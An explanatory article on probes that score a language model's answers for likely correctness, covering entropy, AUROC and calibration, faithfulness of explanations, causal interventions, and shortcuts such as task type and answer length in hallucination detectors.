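# Explaining Language Model Confidence Scores: Probes on Raw Activations and Interpretable Features

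## Confidence, correctness and what counts as an explanation

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by choosing one token after another, and its false statements are as fluent as its true ones. Researchers have therefore built detectors that give an answer a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is correct. One common detector is the probe, a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. Probes often separate right answers from wrong ones well, at least on questions like those in their training data, but they don't explain their scores. In newer work, researchers try to provide an explanation, either by building scores from quantities with a stated meaning or by breaking the activations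 into parts that people can label.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" instead of Canberra. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models encode correctness, opens with this mistake. Suppose also that a probe takes the activations at the end of the answer and returns a score of 0.42. If the probe's scores match real frequencies, about 42 in every 100 answers with this score are right, so the user should look the answer up. The user learns very little else from the score. It may be low because the model gave similar probabilities to two cities, or because the probe gives low scores to geography questions in general or to one-word answers.

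The cause of the 0.42 score matters because the remedies differ. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, recommend that a model abstain when the question is ambiguous, and that developers use retrieval or further training when the model lacks the knowledge. If the score comes from a quirk of the probe, neither remedy addresses the problem.

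### Hidden states and the residual stream

While a model processes text, it holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, it has 4,096 entries, and the model revises it in 32 successive layers. Each layer has two components. The attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each one reads its current value and adds something to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write for layer ℓ as

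h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

with a normalisation step left out for simplicity. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The hidden state after layer 16 is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that sixteen attention modules and sixteen MLPs have added to it. After the last layer the model converts the vector into one number per token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token.

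Probes usually take their input from this stream because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, it is the only channel through which the components communicate across layers and positions. Any information about uncertainty that a later layer uses has to pass through it.

The stream is hard to explain, though, because no operation in it singles out individual entries, as Barez and colleagues note. Information may therefore lie along any direction, meaning any weighted combination of entries. Telling the user in our example that entry 2,071 was unusually high would not give them a reason.

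### Output uncertainty is not correctness

Output uncertainty is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a question with four options, the usual measure is the Shannon entropy

H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ + p₄ log p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that the model gives to the options. Turn the capital question into a multiple choice, and let the model give Sydney 0.40, Canberra 0.35, Melbourne 0.15 and Perth 0.10. With natural logarithms the four terms contribute 0.37, 0.37, 0.28 and 0.23, and the entropy is 1.25. That is close to the maximum of 1.39, which the model would reach by giving every city 0.25. With all the probability on one city the entropy would be zero.

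Nothing in the formula refers to the right answer. Swap the figures for Sydney and Canberra and the model is right instead of wrong, with the entropy still at 1.25. All four combinations of confidence and correctness can occur:

| Case | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident and right | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
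| Uncertain and right | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Uncertain and wrong | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.25 |

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, sort real predictions by Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into these four groups. They treat the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and discard the middle half. A prediction therefore counts as confident only relative to the same model's other predictions on MMLU.

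Entropy over answer options is only one source of confidence. Token probability is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, often adjusted for length. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure". P(True) is the probability the model puts on "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and taking the entropy over the groups. Grouping counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer, whereas uncertainty over tokens mixes doubt about the fact with doubt about the phrasing.

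Asking the model to check its own answers does not remove the confident errors. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model its own answers to several thousand trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. The model marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

### Ranking and calibration

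Researchers judge a confidence score on two properties that are easy to confuse. One is ranking, which they measure with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose a detector gives three correct answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect answers 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

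The other property is calibration, the agreement between scores and how often answers are right. Among answers with a score of 0.7, about 70% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far scores are from this ideal. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar scores, find the gap between the average score and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a detector gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If it gives ten others a score of 0.5 and four are right, the gap is 0.1, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.15. The result depends partly on how researchers choose the groups.

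A detector can have good calibration and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that is right 70% of the time and always has confidence 0.7. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. A detector that gives ten correct answers 0.99 and ten incorrect answers 0.95 has an AUROC of 1.0, but a user who read 0.95 as a probability would expect nine or ten of the incorrect answers to be right.

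Real signals diverge less sharply. Gemma 3's first answers to the trivia questions were right 75.5% of the time. For these answers, Kumaran and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.74 and an ECE of 0.13 for stated confidence, compared with 0.76 and 0.20 for token log-probabilities. The log-probabilities ranked the answers about as well as stated confidence did, perhaps slightly better, but matched the actual frequency of correct answers less closely.

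Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment, and complain that they found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) favors AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale but still ranks answers usefully. Calibration lets the user with a score of 0.42 interpret that number on its own, while ranking is the natural place to start for someone comparing detectors. AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. A developer with labelled answers can therefore often fix a badly scaled score afterwards, but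 this kind of rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

How well output uncertainty tracks correctness depends heavily on the questions. On MMLU, Patel and colleagues find that entropy alone predicts whether Llama-3.1-8B is right with an AUROC of 0.805. Cho and colleagues tested four models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Token entropy reached only 0.51 to 0.52 there, while probes on the same models reached 0.80 to 0.94. The two studies use different models and formats, so this contrast is loose. A comparison within one model is firmer. For Qwen2-7B, Cho and colleagues report that P(True) reached 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA. Misconceptions belong in the confident-and-wrong row of the table above, where output signals are of little use. These results are limited because Cho and colleagues gave the models ready-made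 right and wrong answers instead of letting them write their own.

### What an explanation can be about

Suppose a tool attaches a sentence to the score of 0.42: "Low confidence because the model is torn between two cities." This could be a claim about any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It could be a claim about the probe, namely that signs of competition between two city names lowered its output. We can check this by examining the probe, without a theory of how the language model arrives at its answers.

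It could instead be a claim about what the language model represents, namely that its hidden state contains information about two competing cities, whether or not this probe responds to that information. Researchers usually support such claims by training a probe to recover the information, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that predicts grammatical categories with 85% accuracy. The probe could be relying on the identity of each word, which mostly determines its category, so the accuracy alone doesn't show that the model encodes grammatical category.

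Or it could be a claim about causes, that competition between the cities made the model uncertain or led it to write "Sydney". A probe that successfully recovers information does not establish this either. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe after the language model and on a different task, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe found. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets where every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property could not help a model with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models' representations. To show that a model uses something in its hidden state, researchers have to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

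An accurate explanation is usually called "faithful". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation of a confidence score could describe either the detector or the language model, so "faithful" alone is ambiguous. An explanation is *faithful to the score* if it correctly states what made the detector return its number, and *faithful to the model* if it correctly states what made the language model uncertain or wrong.

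An explanation can be faithful to the probe's score without being faithful to the model, and vice versa. Suppose the probe gives lower scores to one-word answers. "The score is low because the answer is one word long" is then faithful to the score, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote "Sydney". If the model wrote "Sydney" because its training text mentions Sydney far more often than Canberra, an explanation that said so would be faithful to the model but wrong about the score, since the probe responds only to length.

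Both senses differ from plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as how convincing people find an explanation. The sentence about two cities is plausible to anyone who knows that people mix up Sydney and Canberra, and it would be just as plausible if the tool had never examined the activations. For this reason, they argue that neither human ratings of explanations nor the performance of users who receive them can measure faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and make better decisions, though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its output.

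Faithfulness to the score is the easier of the two to test, because a probe is small and its weights can be inspected. Researchers can remove whatever the explanation names from the probe's input and check whether the score of 0.42 changes, or measure how closely a simplified version of the probe reproduces its scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the language model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on proxy tests that make different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because an explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong on some inputs.

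## How a probe computes its score and why the score gives no reason

A probe like the one that gave "Sydney" a score of 0.42 is usually a list of weights, one for each entry of the hidden state, plus a constant. To get the score, researchers multiply each entry by its weight, add up the results and the constant, and convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. Anyone who has the weights can check the sum, but its terms don't correspond to anything that a user, or even the researchers, could name.

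### Building a probe

Researchers start with questions whose answers they know. They may let the model answer and then grade its answers, as Kumaran and colleagues did in 7,227 trivia trials. Kumaran's team trained separate probes to predict whether the model would endorse its first answer, whether it would change that answer, and whether its second answer was right. Cho and colleagues instead gave the model a right and a wrong answer to each TruthfulQA question. Both answers in a pair have the same topic and difficulty, so a probe can't use either property to tell them apart.

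The next step is to run the text through the model and save its hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so an answer of twenty tokens produces 640 vectors, and a simple probe uses one of them. That vector usually comes from the last token, because attention only brings in information from earlier positions, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole answer. It also matters whether the hidden state comes from before or after the answer. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked five open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters how confident they were, once before they answered and once after, and trained probes on the last token of each prompt. The probes trained on the prompts after the answer had lower calibration error in most layers.

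The choice of layer can make a large difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.59 at the first layer, 0.92 at layer 16 and 0.87 at the last. Researchers therefore train probes at many layers and keep the best one. They need to choose it using questions that aren't in the final test, because the best of 32 probes will score well partly by luck. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how training data shapes what models know, uses a separate development set to choose the layer.

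The standard probe is a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the vector of weights, b is the constant, and w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … over all entries. If w·h + b is zero, the score is 0.5, and if it is −0.32, the score is 0.42.

To fit w and b, researchers minimise a loss over the training answers. The loss is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one, so a score of 0.42 gives a loss of 0.87 if the answer is right and 0.54 if it is wrong. They usually add a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Cho and colleagues had 640 to 1,280 examples per dataset, while the hidden states of the larger models have several thousand entries. With more weights than examples, a probe without the penalty could usually fit its training labels perfectly in infinitely many ways.

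Finally, researchers test the probe on held-out questions. Cho and colleagues divide the questions into five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has been used for testing. They keep all answers to a question in the same group, so no question is used for both training and testing in the same round.

The approach dates from 2022 and 2023. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added an output head to models of up to 52 billion parameters and trained it to estimate, at the last token of a question, the chance that the model would answer correctly. They describe this as finetuning, whereas a probe, as the term is used here, leaves the model unchanged. They raise the possibility that the head learns how hard a question is in general instead of whether this model knows the answer. They compared two models of similar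 ability with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. They acknowledge that this only partly addresses the concern.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a separate classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the hidden states of two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a neural network with three hidden layers, trained on five topics and tested on a sixth. Later researchers found that linear classifiers also work. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that Azaria and Mitchell used only affirmative statements. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) treats their classifier's output as a confidence score, and *LUMOS* applies the classifier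 to each option of a multiple-choice question and picks the option with the highest score.

### A signal with few dimensions

Cho and colleagues give the most detailed account of what a linear probe detects. They trained probes on 11 open models from five families, from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-14B. On TruthfulQA, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 for that GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B.

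The researchers then examined how many directions in the hidden state a probe needs. They used partial least squares, which finds the directions along which hidden states vary most closely with the labels. They reduced each hidden state to its coordinates along a few of these directions and trained a probe on those coordinates alone. On every model, these reduced probes did best with two to eight directions. The probe on GPT-2 fell from 0.76 with three directions to 0.62 with 32, though the one on Qwen2.5-14B lost only about 0.01. They infer that the extra directions carry variation unrelated to correctness, which a probe trained on a limited number of labels fits as noise. The reduction may still lose information for some models. The full probes on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.80 and 0.97, while the best reduced probes reached 0.76 and 0.92. The two largest models showed no such gap.

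Within the reduced space, an even simpler rule works as well as a trained probe. Average the hidden states of the right answers in the training data to get μc, do the same for the wrong answers to get μi, and score a new hidden state x by its distance to each average:

conf(x) = e^(−‖x − μc‖) / (e^(−‖x − μc‖) + e^(−‖x − μi‖))

The score equals σ(‖x − μi‖ − ‖x − μc‖), where σ is the sigmoid function, x is the hidden state, and μc and μi are the average hidden states for right and wrong answers. A hidden state 2.00 units from the right-answer average and 1.68 units from the wrong-answer average scores 0.42. Across nine models, this rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. It also needs few labels. On GPT-2, 25 labeled examples gave an AUROC of 0.69, about 90% of the value with all the data.

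Under this rule, the score in the Sydney example means that the hidden state lay slightly closer to the average wrong answer than to the average right one. This description is accurate, but it only restates the score as a comparison of two distances, so the user still doesn't know what made this answer resemble the wrong ones.

All these figures come from prewritten answers. In one experiment, Cho and colleagues instead let Qwen2-7B choose its own answers to multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and the AUROC of the two-averages rule fell from 0.96 to 0.69. They conclude that their main results show where models encode correctness, not how well a detector would work in deployment.

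### What interventions on the direction can show

A high AUROC doesn't show that the model uses what a probe detects, so Cho and colleagues also ran three kinds of intervention. They warn against treating the three as interchangeable.

The first was steering. While the model writes an answer, the researchers add a multiple α of the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token:

h′ = h + αŵ

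where ŵ is the weight vector rescaled to a fixed length. They tested this on 617 TruthfulQA questions that they had not used to find the direction. Qwen2-7B's error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at α = −5 and 52% at α = +5. A random direction and a direction at right angles to ŵ each changed it by less than one percentage point.

Steering is the only one of the three tests that examined what the language model wrote, so it is the best evidence that the direction affects answers. However, the effect is small, and the control results are less clear in some of the other five models tested. In Gemma-2-2B, steering along the probe's direction shifted the error rate by 2.8 points, while steering along a control direction at right angles to it shifted the rate by 4.5 points the other way. The grading was also crude. An answer counted as correct if it shared more tokens with the reference right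 answers than with the wrong ones, so a change in wording could register as a change in accuracy. Even a clear result would show only that the model responds to steering along this direction, not that the direction played a part when the model wrote "Sydney" without steering.

The second intervention, erasure, removes a direction from the hidden states. A method called RLACE searches for the direction whose removal most impairs linear classifiers. After Cho and colleagues removed it, the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models. They take this to show that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness.

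That conclusion holds for linear probes, the only kind tested. Making a probe fail doesn't show that the language model depends on the direction. Showing that would require removing the direction while the model is answering and checking whether it makes more mistakes.

They also tried an older form of erasure, which removes the direction a classifier has learned, trains a new classifier on what is left and repeats the process. After 32 rounds, the AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75. A probe's weight vector is therefore only one of many that can pick up the signal.

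The third test, distributed alignment search, looks for a small set of directions that control a prediction. The researchers take one right and one wrong answer, swap their coordinates along these directions, and train the directions so that the swap flips the prediction. They tried set sizes from 1 to 32 in five models and found the highest AUROC with one to five directions. They conclude that the causal effect fits in at most five dimensions, but AUROC was only slightly lower at other sizes. For Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it was 0.943 with one direction, 0.944 with three and 0.935 with 32.

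The search used saved hidden states and flipped a classifier's prediction, but it did not change the language model's answer. "Causal" in this finding therefore refers to what changes the classifier's output, which is relevant to whether an explanation is faithful to the score.

### Why the weights have no readable parts

A lender can explain a credit score by listing the factors that contributed most, such as missed payments. We can likewise list the largest terms in a probe's w·h. These terms are exact, but they depend on which axes we use to write the hidden state.

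If a hidden state has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and a probe has weights w = (0.6, −0.2), the first entry contributes 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the second contributes −0.2 × 1 = −0.2, for a sum of 1.0. Adding b = −1.32 gives a total of −0.32 and a score of 0.42. The first entry seems to support the answer, and the second seems to count slightly against it.

Rotating the axes with the matrix whose rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) changes the hidden state to (0.4, 2.2) and the weights to (0.52, 0.36).

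| Axes | First contribution | Second contribution | Sum | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Rotated | 0.208 | 0.792 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The score is the same, but now the second entry contributes most and no entry lowers the score. Applying any rotation to both vectors leaves w·h unchanged. Training doesn't favor either description, because the squared weights add up to 0.40 in both cases and the penalty is therefore equal. Two researchers who stored the same hidden states in different axes would obtain equivalent probes and identical scores, but would attribute those scores to different entries.

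A real model's axes are not entirely arbitrary. In Cho and colleagues' data, entries with large values dominate the raw hidden states. On GPT-2, the two-averages rule had an AUROC of 0.47 when they applied it to the full raw states, and 0.72 after they rescaled every entry to a similar spread. Kumaran and colleagues and Kale rescale entries in the same way before training. Rescaling treats each entry separately, so the resulting probe depends on the choice of axes, and the exact equivalence in the example no longer holds. This makes some axes more natural than others but doesn't give them a meaning, because an entry can have unusually large values without standing for anything we can describe.

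The weights would be hard to interpret even if we agreed on the axes, because entries are often correlated. Suppose two entries always have the same value in the training data. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) then all give the same scores. A penalty on squared weights selects (0.5, 0.5), but this reflects the penalty, not the language model. If the two entries are nearly equal and the penalty is weak, a slightly different set of training questions can shift most of the weight from one to the other, or turn a positive weight negative, while hardly changing the scores.

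Reducing the hidden state to a few directions still doesn't explain the score. Cho and colleagues use two to eight dimensions and write, "What the dimensions encode is open." Partial least squares finds the small space that contains the signal, but any rotation of the axes within that space would work equally well. They say naming the directions would require a method that guarantees a unique set of axes.

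Kale views linear probes more favourably and keeps them partly because they remain "readily interpretable". They are easier to interpret than nonlinear probes. For a hidden state of 4,096 entries, a network with the layer sizes that Azaria and Mitchell used has about 1.09 million parameters, and the effect of one entry depends on the values of the others. A linear probe has 4,097 parameters, and raising an entry by one unit always changes the total by that entry's weight. We can also calculate the smallest change to h that would raise a score of 0.42 to 0.5. In the example's original axes, that change is (0.48, −0.16).

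So a linear probe is interpretable in the sense that we can follow its arithmetic, predict how it will respond to any change in the hidden state, and compare its direction with another probe's. This is useful to researchers. The arithmetic fully explains how the probe got from the hidden state to 0.42, but only in terms of coordinates, so it doesn't tell the user what was wrong with the answer.

### Many causes behind one score

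The probe in the example also gives the same score to all hidden states with the same total. With the same weights, h = (1, −2) contributes 0.6 and 0.4, which again add up to 1.0 and give a score of 0.42, even though this hidden state is at right angles to the first one, (2, 1). In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, hidden states with the same score can still differ in 4,095 dimensions. Answers that are wrong for different reasons can therefore get the same score.

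*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for two reasoning models, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The models made at least four attempts at each of about 36,000 hard mathematics problems. For every wrong attempt, the researchers went back to several points in the model's reasoning, let it continue from each point at least eight times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They treated an attempt as recoverable at a given point if the success rate at that point, or at any later point they checked, was above 10%.

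There were three kinds of failure. In a capability gap, the attempt was unrecoverable from the start. In a near miss, it was still recoverable at the last point checked. In the remaining cases, the attempt was recoverable until one step put the right answer out of reach. A fresh attempt may well succeed after a near miss but has little chance when there is a capability gap.

The researchers trained a "confidence probe" to predict whether the final answer was right. The probe is a small transformer with about 15 to 17 million parameters that takes in hidden states from the successive steps of an attempt, so it is much more flexible than a linear probe. It did reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models and an expected calibration error of 0.014 for the smaller model and 0.024 for the larger. A classifier that used only features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length,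 did almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77.

The probe missed some kinds of failure more often than others. The table gives the share of wrong attempts it missed, meaning those it scored 0.5 or higher.

| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| One step made the attempt unrecoverable | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

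A probe can be well calibrated and still miss most errors, because calibration averages over all attempts and only 17% to 20% of them were wrong. A user who treated scores below 0.5 as warnings would catch only 20% to 28% of capability gaps, but just over half of near misses.

Other differences between the attempts could explain part of the pattern, so Subhnil and colleagues controlled for reasoning length, answer position, problem difficulty and the initial chance of success. In the 8B model, attempts that a single step had made unrecoverable were still 12.5 percentage points more likely to escape detection than near misses. In the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

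They then trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but for wrong attempts they replaced the label "incorrect" with the success rates they had measured along the way. The second probe reversed the order. In the 8B model, it scored a single-step failure above a near miss in 40% of random pairs, compared with 76% for the first probe. The new labels may not account for the whole reversal, because the two probes also differed in training schedule, in how much each step counted during training, and in whether they could use later steps when scoring an earlier one.

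These results cover one family of models on difficult mathematics, and the classification depends on how many continuations the researchers sampled. For about half of the attempts, the hidden state they saved for the final step came from an earlier step. Still, the reversal means we can't infer the kind of failure from the score without knowing how researchers trained the probe. A lower score makes a near miss more likely relative to a single-step failure with one probe and less likely with the other.

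## What a probe may be detecting instead of uncertainty

The low score for "Sydney" may reflect the question's subject, the prompt's format or the text's length. Researchers call such a property a shortcut when it correlates with correctness in the training data but not elsewhere.

A probe can learn shortcuts because they lower its training loss. Suppose half of its training questions are about geography and half are about history, and the model answers 42% of the geography questions and 78% of the history questions correctly. A probe that gives every answer the overall rate of 0.60 has an average loss of 0.67. Giving geography answers 0.42 and history answers 0.78 lowers the loss to 0.60, so training pushes the weights toward any direction that separates the two subjects. The probe then gives "Sydney" a score of 0.42 because the question is about geography, and it would have given "Canberra"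 the same score.

The usual tests would not show that this probe detects only the subject of a question. On new questions with the same mix of subjects, it is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.69. Within each subject, though, every answer gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The higher figure comes entirely from pairs in which the correct answer is about history and the incorrect one is about geography.

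### Task type in RAGTruth

Something similar happened with RAGTruth, a dataset of model responses to prompts that include a source text. Human annotators labelled the responses that contain hallucinations, judging each against its source text. The prompts ask the model to answer questions, write summaries, or turn structured data into prose. For Llama-2 7B, annotators found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-text responses, but only 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

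Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, wrote a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.712, slightly above the published 0.704 for SAPLMA, the classifier by Azaria and Mitchell described earlier. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that combines how strongly the model attends to the source text with how much the MLPs change the hidden state, reached 0.733.

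Testing each task separately prevents a probe from scoring higher by recognising the task. The SAPLMA figures in the table come from Dubanowska and colleagues' own run, which gave a higher overall result than the published one. The logistic regression is a linear probe like the ones in the previous section.

| Detector | All tasks | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
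| Task-type rule | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

All three detectors score higher on the whole dataset than on any of its parts. ReDeEP ranks data-to-text responses worse than chance, yet its overall score looks respectable.

The hidden states contain the information that this shortcut needs. The data-to-text prompts present their data in JSON, which has distinctive brackets and quotation marks. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise these prompts from the last layer's hidden state at the last token, it made no ranking errors on the test set (AUROC 1.0). This doesn't prove that the hallucination detectors use the format. The size of the drop in their AUROC within tasks is better evidence that they do.

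The logistic regression picked up something besides task type, since it beat the rule overall and scored above chance on every task. But what it picked up did not transfer to SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, where it scored 0.514. ReDeEP scored 0.516 there and SAPLMA 0.552. The mix of tasks in RAGTruth can't fully explain this failure, because a probe trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering part scored 0.509 on SQuAD. Probes trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

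Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on cues specific to a task or dataset. Failed transfer is consistent with that conclusion, but it could also occur because the language model represents errors differently in the two datasets. A direction that tracks real errors in one may then be useless in the other. In either case, an explanation of a score on RAGTruth may not apply to the same score on SQuAD.

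### Negation

A probe can also learn a shortcut because its training data never separates two properties. For the affirmative statements that Azaria and Mitchell used, "this is true" and "this is true and contains no negation" always have the same label, so the training loss is the same whichever one the probe detects.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested SAPLMA on negated sentences, for which the two properties differ. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing. The classifier had apparently learned something closer to the second property than to truth. Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels, has a related problem. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite values, but a direction that detects the presence of a negation meets that requirement just as well as one that tracks truth.

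### Length and authorship

Wrong answers are often longer than right ones. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) compares 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings and finds that hallucinated answers average 76.5 words, while faithful ones average 35.0. The share of answers that contain a number is similar in the two groups (71.1% against 66.9%).

Sometimes the grading rule creates the link between length and correctness. Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and the answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the shared sequence is one word long, which is all of the reference but a sixth of the answer. The combined score is 2 × 1 × (1/6) / (1 + 1/6), or 0.29. Under the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong, while "Canberra"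 alone would get a perfect score. A detector that gives low scores to long answers would predict such labels well.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect of the grading rule by regrading the same answers with a language model as judge. On 200 answers that the researchers also gave to human annotators, the judge agreed with people far more often than ROUGE did. Perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, detected errors in Mistral 7B's answers to real search queries with an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE graded the answers, but only 0.584 when the judge did. Other detectors and datasets showed smaller drops, and for Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, perplexity did slightly better with the judge's grades. Simple statistics of answer length often matched or beat more complex detectors, including semantic entropy. Unlike these detectors, a probe learns from labels, so it could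 absorb the grading rule's bias directly.

Santilli and colleagues, whom Dubanowska and colleagues cite, also found that common uncertainty measures correlate with output length. This correlation doesn't by itself show that the measures rely on length. If wrong answers tend to be longer, a score that responded only to correctness would also correlate with length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) controls for correctness in testing a score based on the model's confidence in its first answer token. It removes the part of both score and length that correctness predicts, then correlates what is left. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlations shrink from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04. On TriviaQA, they weaken only from −0.23 to −0.18 for Llama and from −0.25 to −0.17 for Mistral, so some dependence on length remains there.

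Another check is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four groups by length and finds that its detector's AUROC is between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group, so length differences between the groups can't account for those results.

Such checks are most clearly needed for HaluEval, a benchmark whose right answers come from people and whose wrong answers come from a language model. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports that choosing the shorter of two HaluEval answers picks the right one 95.9% of the time. A classifier that sees only which words occur in an answer separates right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.966. Neither method uses a language model's hidden states. The researchers therefore left HaluEval out of their tests. They also left out TriviaQA, because the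 shorter answer was right 88.8% of the time in their version.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports some of the highest scores on HaluEval. Linear probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, reached AUROCs of 0.997 to 0.998 on the question-answering part of the benchmark. Aiersilan compared the probes with three other kinds of detector, but not with a rule based on answer length or a classifier given only the answer's text, so the probes may be separating human writing from machine writing. Right and wrong answers also form separate clusters in the hidden states, but a difference in authorship could produce such clusters too.

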